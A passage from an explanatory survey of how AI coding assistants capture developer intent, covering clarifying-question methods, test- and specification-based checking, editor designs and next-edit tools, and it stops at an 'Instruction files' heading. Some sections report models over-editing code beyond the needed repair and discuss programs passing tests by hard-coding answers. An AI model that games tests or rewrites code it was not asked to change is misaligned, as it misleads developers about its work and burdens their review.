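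An agent that weighs one question at a time can ask too few. Suppose a request leaves two choices open, and the agent has an even chance of guessing each correctly. The chance that its code matches the developer's intent is 25% with no answers, 50% with one and 100% with both. If each question must add at least 30 percentage points to justify the developer's time, the first isn't worth asking alone because it adds only 25. Asking both is worthwhile because together they add 75 points, more than the 60 required.

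A question doesn't help if every answer leads to the same program, even if the assistant learns something from the answer. Suppose the assistant asks whether the email addresses are for a mailing, and the two answers are equally likely. "Yes" would raise the chance that the developer wants the original order from 70% to 80%, and "no" would lower it to 60%. The assistant would keep the original order in both cases, so it would be right 70% of the time, the same as if it hadn't asked.

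The agent may also be able to find the answer in the project. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that when one person is helping with several tasks, an agent that searches for information on one task leaves that person free to help with the others.

Estimating the probabilities is the hard part of applying the rule. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a version in which the agent samples possible questions and actions, then compares the best question with the best action. But a model that is confident in the wrong reading will underestimate the value of asking, and models are bad at detecting whether a request is ambiguous. Some researchers therefore look for signs of ambiguity in the programs a model writes.

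### Disagreement between sampled programs

Mu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *ClarifyGPT*, assume that a clear request leads a model to write programs that behave alike, and an unclear one leads to programs that behave differently. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes some test inputs, and software varies them to produce many more, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list.
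2. The model writes 25 programs for the request, and the software runs them all on the same inputs.
3. If all the outputs agree, the method treats the request as clear and returns one of the programs. If not, it groups the programs by output and shows the model one from each group. The model works out why they differ and writes questions for the developer.
4. The software adds the questions and answers to the request, and the model writes the final program.

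If the programs disagree about the earlier request to remove duplicates, the model could ask whether a repeated number should stay once or disappear.

Mu and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4 on 427 short Python problems, and it flagged 140 of them as unclear. Ten researchers and developers answered the questions, and GPT-4's pass@1 on the whole set rose from 71% to 81%. But these participants weren't expressing their own intentions. They could work out the answers from the tests and expected outputs in their questionnaires. The experiment shows that accurate answers help GPT-4, but not that developers can supply them.

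The gain also depended on worked examples in the prompts. GPT-4 averaged 62.4% across five benchmarks on its own. With ClarifyGPT and simulated answers to its questions, the average was 63.1% without examples and 69.6% with three examples per prompt.

The method produces no question when all the programs share a wrong assumption. All 25 versions of `average_rating` would probably include the zeros, because nothing in the request suggests leaving them out. More samples help only if the model sometimes writes a version that excludes the zeros. If it does so 10% of the time, there is a 7% chance that 25 independent samples will contain no such version. If it does so 1% of the time, the chance is 78%.

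The programs can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the request. One faulty program out of 25 is enough to make ClarifyGPT ask questions. If each program has an independent 4% chance of a bug that affects the outputs, it will ask questions for 64% of perfectly clear requests. Programs can also differ in ways the developer doesn't care about, such as the order of a list that the developer only wants to count, and ClarifyGPT treats these differences like any other.

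### Questions whose answers change the program

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with the questions and then tests whether the answers would matter. The model lists possible questions in rounds, until two rounds in a row add nothing new or it reaches a limit. It then writes two plausible answers to each question. It discards questions that don't concern the program's required behaviour, and those that the request already answers, provided it can cite the text that answers them.

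For each remaining question, the model writes three programs based on one answer and three based on the other. The software runs all six on the same seven or more inputs. An output counts as stable if at least two of the three programs for an answer produce it. The software keeps the question if the two answers lead to different stable outputs on at least one input.

Suppose the question is whether to keep one copy of a repeated number, and the input is [1, 2, 2]. The three programs for "yes" return [1, 2]. Two of the programs for "no" return [1] and the third crashes, but the question still passes. A question about which kind of loop to use would fail, because all six programs would return the same list.

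The model picks one question at a time from those that remain, taking earlier answers into account. It asks at most five and can stop sooner.

CONTRA partly fixes ClarifyGPT's blind spot because it doesn't need the programs to differ by chance. But the model still has to generate the question, and nothing in the description of `average_rating` suggests asking about zeros. CONTRA also applies only part of the rule for asking. It checks that the answer could change the program, but not how likely each answer is or how much the developer cares, so a question with an almost certain answer can pass.

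The same research group had already built a benchmark for this problem in *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026). They took 419 problems from a public collection of programming exercises, deleted one to three details from each, and recorded the question that would recover each deleted detail. A model's question counts as good if GPT-4o judges that it matches a recorded one. The CONTRA tests also include 80 complete problems, which show how often a method asks unnecessary questions.

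The table compares CONTRA with Claude Code and OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents. All three used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model.

| Method | Recorded questions it asked | Its questions that matched a recorded one | F1 score | Complete problems on which it asked anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONTRA | 20.7% | 19.1% | 19.9% | 5.0% |
| Claude Code | 6.3% | 20.9% | 9.6% | 5.0% |
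| OpenHands | 8.4% | 14.3% | 10.6% | 32.5% |

CONTRA asked more than three times as many of the recorded questions as Claude Code, but it still missed four out of five. These figures are weak evidence of how Claude Code performs as most people use it, since it normally runs Anthropic's own models. CONTRA did better with stronger models, asking 37% of the recorded questions with GPT-5.5 and 44% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only an instruction to ask when something was unclear, the same models asked 15% and 32%.

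These better questions barely improved the code. GPT-5.5's pass@1 rose from 62.5% to 64.6%, and Gemini's from 56.1% to 57.3%, fewer than ten extra problems for each model. This is probably because strong models can often guess the deleted detail, or have memorized it from the public version of the problem. A question has little value if the model would have guessed the answer, but ClarifyCodeBench still counts it as good. On these problems, asking too few questions may be a less serious fault than the scores suggest.

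### What the benchmarks measure

Two other benchmarks set up the problem differently. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) uses short programming tasks, while *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses whole software projects.

| | ClarifyCodeBench | ClarEval | SWE-Clar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the ambiguity | Two PhD students deleted details | GPT-4o removed the goal, removed a constraint or made a term vague | The requests, based on real freelance jobs, leave out many requirements |
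| Who plays the developer | Software that returns a stored answer when GPT-4o finds a match | A script of stored answers | GPT-5.6 Luna, with the full requirements |
| What counts as good questioning | Asking the recorded questions early | Recovering the missing details in few turns | Explaining the requirements afterwards and delivering software that passes every test |

In the original ClarifyCodeBench tests, the models rarely asked questions. Problems needed an average of 1.65 questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.29, and only 0.24 when it reasoned first. When a problem had two gaps, no model asked about both in more than 8% of cases. GPT-5, which wrote the best code, solved 52.5% of the problems when it received the full text and 41% when it had to ask for the missing details.

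Some of that loss may not come from ambiguity. In one example, Fang and colleagues deleted a sample answer from a problem, and the model returned a palindrome that was too long, even though the remaining text still specified the shortest one. In another, the model started with an empty stack of cards, although the request still specified 100. In both cases the model failed to follow a stated requirement, so a question would not have been the natural remedy.

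ClarEval's results look far better. GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing details, averaging 1.5 turns per recovered detail, and Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93%, averaging 1.9. But the agents' instructions encouraged them to clarify, and some of the gaps are obvious, such as a request with no stated goal. The agents could also ask several questions in one message, whereas ClarifyCodeBench allows one per turn.

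GPT5-Coder tended to group its questions, while Qwen2.5-Coder often asked one and waited for the answer before identifying the next gap. Grouping questions interrupts the developer less often and avoids the problem of weighing each question alone. But ClarEval counts turns rather than questions, so an agent could score well by asking many questions in one turn.

SWE-Clar comes closest to paid work, as its 100 tasks are based on jobs from the freelance platform Upwork that paid at least $4,000 each. The agent can question a simulated client without limit, then builds the software without further contact. GPT-6 Astra's software passed every test on 67% of the tasks, compared with 63% for Claude Opus 5 and 60% for Claude Fable 5.1. In a separate run, the agents answered questions about what the client wanted, and GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5%.

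To measure how much the conversation helped, Li and colleagues ran two of the weaker models with different amounts of information.

| Model | No contact with the client | Questions before coding | Questions during coding too | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 26% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 13% | 71% |

Asking helps much more in SWE-Clar than in the CONTRA tests, because the missing details are harder to guess. They include how to start the program and what form its output should take, and the acceptance tests depend on both. Because the instructions tell agents to ask about such details, SWE-Clar measures how well agents question a client, rather than whether they recognise that they should.

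Both models did worse when they could keep asking questions while they coded. The researchers suspect that the agents confused new answers with earlier assumptions. This suggests that assistants should ask early, though stronger models may handle late answers better.

Asking good questions is also not enough to produce working software. In Peng, Huang and colleagues' *ICAE-Bench* (2026), agents turn a vague description into a complete project and can ask up to 16 questions. GPT-5.5 uncovered 74% of the hidden constraints, but its software passed only 37% of the test cases. On a smaller set of projects, the researchers added all the available answers to the description before the agents started. Four of the six models still scored lower than they did with a complete, well-organised document.

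### Simulated developers and real ones

All four benchmarks use a simulated developer who answers immediately, never loses patience and knows the right answers. A real developer may not have decided yet, or may give a wrong answer. If the developer can answer only half the time, the gain from the email question falls from 22 points to 11, but the interruption is just as disruptive.

Even a simulated client with the full requirements makes mistakes. In SWE-Clar, a second copy of the model reviewed each reply before the agent received it, a check that real clients don't have. The reviewer sent back 561 of 4,418 replies, and about 300 of those 561 were wrong.

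Studies comparing simulated users with real people come from outside programming. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on retail customer service. Changing the model that played the customer changed the agents' success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Compared with real users, simulated ones made agents look better on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators made tasks easier for the agents and inflated the agents' success rates.

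Mu and colleagues defend their simulation by pointing out that GPT-4 scored almost as well with simulated answers (79%) as with human ones (81%). But both the simulator and the participants could see the expected outputs, so the close match doesn't show that a simulator answers like a developer who has only a rough idea of what they want.

Simulations can also understate the value of questions. A real developer may volunteer a related fact, such as what a zero rating means. A question can also make a developer consider an overlooked case while the design is still easy to change. The benchmarks can't measure that benefit because they fix the requirements in advance. A developer who struggles with an abstract question may still be able to say whether a test's expected result is right.

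Few studies involve people using an assistant that asks questions. In *Curiosity by Design* (2025), participants strongly preferred a coding assistant that asked clarifying questions over ordinary language models. This suggests that people don't simply find questions annoying, but Bo and colleagues' debugging experiment showed that preference is a poor measure of whether the code is right. None of these studies measures whether answering an assistant's questions saves developers time in their daily work.

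### Where questions fit

Questions suit chat assistants and agents better than inline completion. A developer can reject a wrong one-line suggestion in a few seconds. Asking a question first could save little more than that, and reading and answering it would usually take longer. Inline completion also leaves no time to find a good question. JetBrains aims to answer most completion requests within half a second, while ClarifyGPT has to write and run 25 programs, and CONTRA has to write and run six for each question it tests.

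Developers already seem to divide their work in a way that fits this. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), a study of Copilot users, participants preferred inline suggestions for small, simple changes and chat for debugging and for work that needed more context or an explanation. Writing a comment and expecting a 40-line function is closer to the work they preferred chat for, even if the code appears at the cursor.

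An agent can also raise its doubts after it has written the code. Fang and colleagues built a version of CONTRA as a Claude Code plugin that lists the decisions the agent made without being told. In their demonstration, a developer asks for support for the Brotli compression format in the Python library Requests. The new code needs at least version 1.25 of another package, but the project still accepts version 1.21.1. Claude Code's summary omits this, but the plugin lists it along with four other decisions.

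The researchers also ran the plugin on 40 small tasks from real Python projects. Of the 262 decisions it listed, 116 came only from a separate review of the changes, not from the agent's own account. The researchers did not test whether developers found the list useful.

In the demonstration, the agent took 40 seconds to write the code, and the report appeared about 90 seconds later. A report is less disruptive than a question because the developer can read it at a convenient moment. But the longer the developer waits, the more new code may depend on a choice that turns out to be wrong.

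## Tests and specifications as statements of intent

An assistant can also ask the online shop's developer about a single result, such as whether `average_rating([5, 4, 0])` should return 3.0, instead of asking how the function should treat zeros. A developer who knows that a zero means "no rating" has a good chance of noticing that the answer should be 4.5.

A written description has to specify the result for every input, including inputs the developer hasn't thought of, and reading code requires working out what each line does. An example covers only one input, and a developer can often judge the result without reading any code.

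Lahiri uses the term intent formalization for turning an informal request into specifications that a computer can check. A test is the simplest kind.

### How TiCoder narrows down the programs

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe a system called TiCoder that asks developers about tests:

1. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests for the request.
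2. The software runs every test on every program.
3. It picks the test that divides the programs most evenly and asks the developer whether the expected result is right.
4. The developer answers yes, no or "undefined", which means that the function should never receive that input. After a yes or no, the software discards the programs that conflict with the answer.
5. After a few rounds, the developer receives the remaining programs, ranked by how many of the generated tests they pass, and the approved tests.

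If p programs pass a test and f fail it, the test's score is the smaller number divided by the larger:

score = min(p, f) / max(p, f)

A test that splits the programs evenly scores 1, and either answer from the developer removes half of them. A test on which all the programs agree scores 0.

Lahiri gives the example of a request to find the shared elements of two lists, with these two tests:

```python
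common([1, 2, 3], [2, 3, 4]) == [2, 3]
common([1, 2, 2], [2, 2, 3]) == [2, 2]
```

The developer approves the first and rejects the second, because the result should contain each shared number only once.

Suppose ten candidate programs all return [2, 3] for the first pair of lists. For the second pair, five return [2, 2], four return [2], and one returns [2, 2, 2, 2] because it compares every element of one list with every element of the other. The first test scores 0 and the second scores 1. If the developer rejects [2, 2], TiCoder discards the five programs that return it.

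A person would take the rejection to mean that the result must have no repeats. TiCoder's filter only discards programs that return [2, 2] for these two lists, so the program that returns [2, 2, 2, 2] survives. In a second version of TiCoder, the developer supplies the right result, and answering [2] would discard all six faulty programs.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested both versions on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP, with a simulated developer who always answered correctly. On MBPP, one yes-or-no answer raised GPT-4's share of correct programs from 67% to 82%, and five raised it to 84%. For 13% of the problems, none of GPT-4's 100 candidates was correct, so no answer could have helped. With the version that asks for results, the paper reports an average gain of about 46 percentage points after five answers, but the gains in its table of seven models average about 33.

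Some of the gain comes from TiCoder ranking programs by the tests they pass, rather than from the developer's answers. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), an earlier paper on the system, compares it with CodeT, which ranks programs using generated tests without asking the developer any questions. On HumanEval, TiCoder needed two answers from the developer to outperform CodeT.

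### The experiment with 15 programmers

Fakhoury and colleagues also tested TiCoder with people. The study lists six participants from industry and nine from academia, although Lahiri describes them as 15 professional developers.

Each participant worked on three short tasks, using a different assistant for each. Each task came with five programs, four of them faulty, and the participant had up to 15 minutes to say whether any was correct and, if so, which one. One assistant displayed all five programs. The other two first asked the participant about two tests and discarded programs based on the answers.

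| Assistant | Correct judgements | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows all five programs | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Asks whether each test's result is right | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Asks for each test's result | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the rise to 64% is not. Both versions of TiCoder significantly reduced mental load, but the differences in time could be due to chance.

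The experiment was small. Each participant used each assistant once, so 84% is about 13 correct judgements out of 15, compared with 6 for the plain assistant.

The comparison also favours TiCoder. The researchers chose tasks for which the model could write reasonable tests and made sure that correct answers would eliminate at least one faulty program. The plain assistant supplied no tests, so part of the gain may come from having examples to run or fewer programs to read. A fairer comparison would have shown the same tests to everyone.

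Participants judged the programs against someone else's description and could not edit the code. The result is good evidence that tests help programmers judge short functions, but weaker evidence of how well tests help them express their own intent.

One task supports the idea that judging a result is easier than producing one. The function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, and a test used the list [1, 2, 4, 6]. Everyone who saw the suggested result, 0, accepted it. When participants had to supply the result, half wrongly answered 3.

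Some of those who accepted 0 may have trusted the assistant, and Fakhoury and colleagues warn that participants might not always have caught a wrong suggestion of 3. But in another task, both suggested results were wrong, and everyone who saw them noticed. Only about five people saw each version of a task, so this evidence is limited.

If the developer answers a test wrongly, TiCoder discards every correct program. Developers can't safely approve tests out of habit, because in the 2022 paper the first test TiCoder proposed was right for only 61% of MBPP problems and 73% of HumanEval problems.

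Examples can also help developers understand a request. One participant was confused by the phrase "increasing contiguous subsequence" and could explain their question only by making up a short list of numbers. Participants who already had tests found it easier to ask such questions.

### From tests to proofs

A test covers one input, while a postcondition is a checkable statement that must be true of a function's result for every input. The table shows how much of the intended behavior of `average_rating` each kind of specification would capture.

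| Specification | Example | What a successful check establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Test | `average_rating([5, 4, 0]) == 4.5` | The result is right for this list |
| Postcondition, checked as the program runs | The result is the sum of the non-zero ratings divided by their number, or 0 if there are none | The statement has held for every list processed so far |
| Postcondition with a machine-checked proof | The same statement, in a language such as Dafny | The statement holds for every list the function accepts |

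Proofs take more work. Dafny can try to prove automatically that a program meets its specification, but for most substantial programs someone has to supply intermediate steps.

In some fields, developers can go further and write a complete specification in a specialised language, and software then generates the code from it. Lahiri cites 3DGen, which turns written descriptions of network formats into such specifications. It has produced programs for reading 20 standard formats, with proofs that the code matches the specification.

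None of these methods can show that the specification is what the developer wanted. The original `average_rating` could be proved correct against its one-line description, which doesn't mention the zeros.

### Specifications that accept wrong results

A specification is sound if it accepts every correct result and complete if it rejects every wrong one. Let C(i) be the set of correct results for input i, and let S(i, o) mean that the specification accepts result o for that input. Then, for every i and o:

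- sound: if o is in C(i), then S(i, o)
- complete: if S(i, o), then o is in C(i)

A specification that accepts everything is sound but useless, and one that rejects everything is complete but useless.

Nobody can check these definitions directly, because C(i) depends on what the developer wants. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) uses tests instead. A specification counts as sound if it accepts the expected result of every test. Its completeness score is the share of deliberately altered results that it rejects.

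The paper's main example is a specification that GPT-4 wrote in Dafny for the shared-elements problem. In Python, it amounts to this:

```python
assert all(x in a and x in b for x in result)
assert len(result) == len(set(result))
```

The first line requires everything in the result to be in both lists, and the second forbids repeats. For [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the right result is [4, 5]. The specification accepts it and rejects [6], but it also accepts [4] and [5]. It even accepts the empty list, which contains nothing that could break either rule, so a function that always returned an empty list would pass. The specification needs a third line that requires every shared element to appear:

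```python
assert all(x in result for x in a if x in b)
```

Human reviewers had labelled the original specification "strong", but its completeness score was only 0.6. Lahiri's tool could check 64 specifications, and at least three of those labelled "strong" were too weak. Three others failed because the tests were wrong, including one that gave the cube of 5 as 25.

The completeness score depends on which altered results the tool tests. If the tool had only added wrong numbers and never removed a correct one, the faulty specification would have looked complete.

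### Generated postconditions and real bugs

In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023), Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues tested whether generated postconditions can find real bugs, using 525 corrected Java bugs from the Defects4J collection. GPT-4 and the open model StarChat wrote postconditions for each method that a correction had changed, working mainly from the comments in the code. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if the faulty version violated it and the corrected version passed all the tests with it in place.

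In one case, the comments described a method that wraps text to a given width. GPT-4 wrote a postcondition requiring every line to fit that width, which exposed a bug that made some lines too long.

The postconditions caught 64 of the 525 bugs (12%). That total combines both models and two types of prompt, with ten postconditions per method for each combination. The best single combination caught 47 bugs (9%).

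Newer models do better on this benchmark. *SpecProbe* (Zhang, Wang and Zhai, 2025, since revised to cover later models) reports that GPT-5.5 caught 233 of 726 Defects4J bugs (32%), while GPT-4o caught 88 (12%). But Defects4J is old and public, so GPT-5.5's training data may have included the corrections. On 29 bugs from pull requests opened since July 2025, each model caught four (14%). That sample is small and its bugs may be harder, but it gives no sign that GPT-5.5's large advantage carries over to new code.

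These studies also have a record of which methods were faulty and the corrected code to check against. A developer has neither, so can't tell a useful warning from a false alarm without investigating. About a quarter of GPT-5.5's postconditions compiled but failed on the corrected code.

Zhang and colleagues measured false alarms more directly for a small model they had trained. They generated postconditions for 500 methods that the bug fixes had not touched. The program violated 94 of these postconditions, and 84 of the violations were false alarms. They recommend using the tool on methods that a developer already suspects.

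Postconditions based on comments also can't capture requirements that nobody wrote down. The small model caught none of 39 bugs in code that reads or writes streams of data. One of those bugs added a line break to the output when the input was empty, and no comment had ruled that out.

Even correct postconditions often miss faulty code. Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, asked five models to write postconditions for 420 methods from real Python and Java projects. They counted a set of postconditions as complete only if it was correct and exposed every faulty variant of the method (about 24 on average). GPT-5's sets were correct 48% of the time and complete 26% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's were correct more often (63%) but complete less often (21%).

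This standard is strict because one missed variant makes a set incomplete. But in most of the gaps that Zhang and Zhai inspected, the postconditions only loosely restricted the returned value. Endres and colleagues found the same weakness in GPT-4. Nearly half of the postconditions in their sample checked the type of the result, for example that it was a whole number. These checks exposed only 27% of faulty programs on average, compared with 89% for checks that required a number to equal a particular expression.

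### What approval leaves open

Only the developer can say whether a specification is right. If one model writes both the code and the specification, both can contain the same misunderstanding and so agree with each other. In Lahiri's 2024 study, one of GPT-4's specifications defined "remove duplicates" as keeping one copy of each value, which was not what the tests required.

The developer may also never see the test that matters. Like ClarifyGPT, TiCoder relies on disagreement between programs, so the test for [5, 4, 0] would score 0 if every version of `average_rating` counted the zeros. Occasionally showing the developer an unusual input on which every program agrees would catch some of these cases, but the developer would have to answer more questions.

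A program can also pass every approved test without doing the task. In the extreme case, `average_rating` could return 4.5 whenever it receives exactly [5, 4, 0] and include zeros when averaging any other list. More often, the tests don't run the faulty part of the code.

In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) asked 24 models to write conditions for 40 tasks as Python functions. Automatically generated tests exposed wrong answers that had passed the hand-written tests. In the earlier study of library versions, showing models the error from a visible test raised their scores more on visible tests than on hidden ones. Incomplete tests are enough to explain both results, so neither shows that the models were exploiting the tests.

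Hiding some tests from the agent and preventing it from editing the rest makes it harder for a program to pass without doing the task. Checking a postcondition on many random inputs also helps, because the agent can't hard-code an answer for each one. But if the postcondition is incomplete, a wrong program can still satisfy it on every input.

### Written plans that a computer cannot check

Many developers now record their intent in prose. In specification-driven development, a developer and an agent write down what the software should do before the agent writes the code. GitHub's Spec Kit divides the work into a specification, a plan, a list of tasks and the implementation, and each phase produces a text document for the next.

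GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) calls these specifications "living, executable artifacts", but Lahiri calls them "informal and uncheckable". An agent can act on them, but no program can mechanically check whether the code meets them. *From Prompt to Process* (2026), which compares six such toolkits, identifies Spec Kit's greatest weakness as its dependence on the agent's interpretation.

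The practice has spread quickly. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found specification files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories, apparently including 13,749 from a single app generator. The 21 practitioners they interviewed said that agents behaved more reliably but that planning and review took more effort. These are users' impressions, and eight of the 21 had built such tools themselves.

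A written specification preserves intent that would otherwise disappear with the chat session, so colleagues can review it and later agents can use it. But it can go out of date. Many practitioners included implementation details, which may help the agent but become wrong as the code changes. They mostly compared the specification with the code when they finished a change, and less often afterwards.

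A plan also doesn't ensure that the agent has enough information about the project. In *Spec Kit Agents*, Taghavi and Bhavani (2026) report that agents following written specifications still invented functions and broke a project's design rules. The researchers added steps that search the repository before each phase and check the documents afterwards. Over 128 runs, these steps raised the quality of the results, as judged by a language model, by only 0.15 points on a five-point scale.

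Specifications and tests cover different parts of the developer's intent. The shop's specification could include the sentence "A rating of 0 means the customer gave no rating, so leave it out of averages." That sentence gives the reason for the rule and applies to every function that uses ratings, but nothing fails if the agent ignores it. The test that expects an average of 4.5 for [5, 4, 0] covers only one list, but it fails if the code counts the zero. An agent can draft such a test from the sentence, and the developer can check that 4.5 is correct.

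## Editor designs for expressing and checking intent

With TiCoder, the developer judges a single result. Grounded abstraction matching, which Liu and colleagues built for spreadsheet users, instead turns the generated code back into a request that the user can edit.

In their example, a journalist has a table of astronauts with each person's total hours in space and a list of missions separated by commas:

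1. The journalist types "calculate average mission length". Codex writes Python code, which stays hidden, and the results appear in a new column.
2. Some cells are empty. A separate program analyses the code and displays it as editable steps in English. One step divides the hours by the number of times "STS" appears in the list of missions.
3. Only Space Shuttle flights have that label, so astronauts who flew on other craft have a count of zero. The journalist changes the step to count the commas and add 1.
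4. The edited steps go back to Codex as the new request.

Users also learn from the steps which wording works. The steps are not fully reliable, because Codex produced the same output from the unedited steps only about 85% of the time.

Liu and colleagues tested the design with 24 people on three spreadsheet tasks. Half used the design, and the other half used a version that encouraged them to divide the task into steps, state what kind of result they wanted and avoid relying on background knowledge. Everyone finished every task. People who saw the translated steps took 33 minutes on average, compared with 28 for the other group, and didn't make fewer requests. Neither difference was statistically significant.

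The translated steps helped people deal with partly correct answers. One task was to find houses that met three criteria, and the code often checked only one or two. People with the steps could see what was missing and build on the result. Across all tasks, they moved on to the next part of a problem 19 times, compared with 7 times in the other group. They also said the steps made them trust the output more. But nobody in either group failed a task, so the study can't show whether the steps prevent wrong answers. For `average_rating`, the translation would be something like "add up the ratings and divide by how many there are", and a developer who had forgotten about the zeros would probably approve it.

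### Breaking a goal into linked steps

A developer who wants a login page has to decide what parts it needs before writing a prompt. For *CoLadder*, Yen, Zhu and colleagues (2023) interviewed six programmers about this stage. All six split their tasks into smaller ones, and five arranged these in a hierarchy, for example by indenting lines in the prompt.

CoLadder turns that habit into an interface. The developer puts the goal at the top of a tree and adds smaller steps beneath it, such as adding the input fields and validating the email address. Each step is a block with its own code, which the editor highlights. The developer can change that code by editing or moving the block. If the developer wants the page to validate the address when the user clicks the submit button, but the generated code validates it later, the developer can correct that block without changing the rest of the page.

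In a study with 12 experienced programmers, Yen and colleagues found that the tree helped participants express their plans, control the code and check it without constantly switching between prompt and program. Beginners might benefit less, since they may not know how to divide the problem.

The developer also has to write the tree and keep it up to date. Yen and colleagues repeat an earlier warning that a very detailed breakdown can become a "highly inefficient programming language". For a function as short as `average_rating`, writing the code may be quicker.

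### Highlighting doubtful code

A developer who reads the generated code still has to decide where to look for mistakes. One idea is to highlight the tokens that the model gave a low probability, an option OpenAI has offered in its online playground. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared this with highlighting the tokens a person is likely to edit.

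Correct code can have a low probability when the model has several good choices. Suppose the model is naming a variable and gives `total` a probability of 0.40, `result` 0.35 and `rating_sum` 0.25. Any of these would work, but all three fall below the study's threshold of 0.694, so the editor would highlight whichever one the model wrote. A mistake can also have a high probability. Dividing by `len(ratings)` is the usual way to calculate a mean, so the editor would probably leave that mistake in `average_rating` unmarked.

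For the experiment, Codex wrote faulty solutions to three short exercises. Nine programmers corrected them, six per exercise, and the researchers marked every token that at least four of the six had changed. Another 30 programmers, all employees of a large technology company, then corrected the same solutions. Each programmer had ten minutes per exercise, with a different kind of highlighting every time.

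| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens people had edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

With edit-based highlights, participants worked significantly faster than with probability-based ones and added significantly less code than with no highlights. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Highlighting low-probability code had no measurable benefit. In one exercise, the probability-based highlights marked correct words such as `if` and `return`, while the edit-based ones marked only a stray "0" that needed to be deleted.

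The edit-based highlights were close to an answer key, because they came from people who had already repaired the same three programs with tests to guide them. A real editor would have to predict edits in new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a model to do this on usage records. But those records contain no edit where developers overlooked a mistake, so the model might never highlight the zeros problem.

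Highlights can also make a repair look complete before it is. Deleting the stray "0" made the program pass every test the participants had, but it still failed in one unusual case. Three of the nine people with edit-based highlights submitted that version, as did five of the 21 others. These numbers are too small to show that the highlights made the mistake more likely. Participants also complained that they couldn't tell from a highlight what was wrong or how to fix it.

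### Suggestions that change existing code

Next-edit suggestions can correct a buggy prefix instead of working around it. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *NES*, describe a tool of this kind that more than 20,000 developers use at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. In their example, a developer wants every button on a website to have a label for screen readers:

1. The developer adds the label to the shared definition of a button.
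2. When the cursor is near the code for one type of button, a model suggests the matching change, and the developer presses Tab to accept it.
3. A second model predicts where the next change belongs. Pressing Tab again moves the cursor there, and the first model suggests another edit.

NES infers the developer's goal from recent edits, so the developer never writes a request. In tests, it predicted the right location 75.6% of the time, and 27.7% of its edits exactly matched what the developer had done. Exact match is a strict measure, since a different edit may be just as good. In daily use, the effective acceptance rate was 52% for locations and 43% for edits.

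Recent edits are an unreliable guide when the developer has moved on to something else. To address this in training, *NES* used a language model to judge whether each recorded edit followed from the earlier ones, and changed the correct answer to "keep the code as it is" when it didn't. The system in *Next Edit Prediction* (2025) can't recognize when to leave the code unchanged, so it makes a prediction whenever the developer pauses or starts a new line, even if no related change is needed.

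*Learning Project-wise Subsequent Code Edits via Interleaving Neural-based Induction and Tool-based Deduction* (2026) reports that products such as Cursor predict nearby edits accurately but predict edits in other files less accurately. The paper's system detects when an ordinary editor tool, such as the rename command, can make the edit.

An assistant that can edit existing code can also damage it. Suppose the shop's developer has just changed `average_rating` to skip zeros. A model could suggest changing it back to the usual formula. *Diff Diffusion* (2026) tests for this error and for suggestions that delete valid code.

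### Edits that nobody needed

A correct repair can still change too much. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small errors in each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible repair. About half of the functions needed only a one-token change. For one function that needed a one-line change, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. The result passed the same tests as the one-line repair.

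The researchers calculated the share of the function that each model changed, minus the share that the smallest repair would change. On average, the models that passed the tests changed an extra 19.5% of the function. Adding an instruction to "keep as much of the original code as possible" reduced this to 13.1% and raised the share of successful repairs by 2.3 percentage points. GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort dropped from 29.9% to 15.9%, while Claude Opus 4.7 made small edits with or without the instruction.

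Some of the extra code might be welcome, such as a check for invalid input. But the developer has to review it, and it may change behaviour that the tests don't cover. When Zhu and colleagues inspected 100 of the largest rewrites, they judged 82% of the clear cases unnecessary and the rest valid alternatives.

These were isolated functions averaging ten lines, and results from whole projects are less alarming. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found that agents changed more lines than human developers on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues in Python projects, but 61% of the extra lines were tests and 13% were documentation. Eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than the developers had. A large change is therefore not by itself a sign of over-editing, although on a second benchmark, DeepSWE, most of the extra edits were to code.

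### Instruction files

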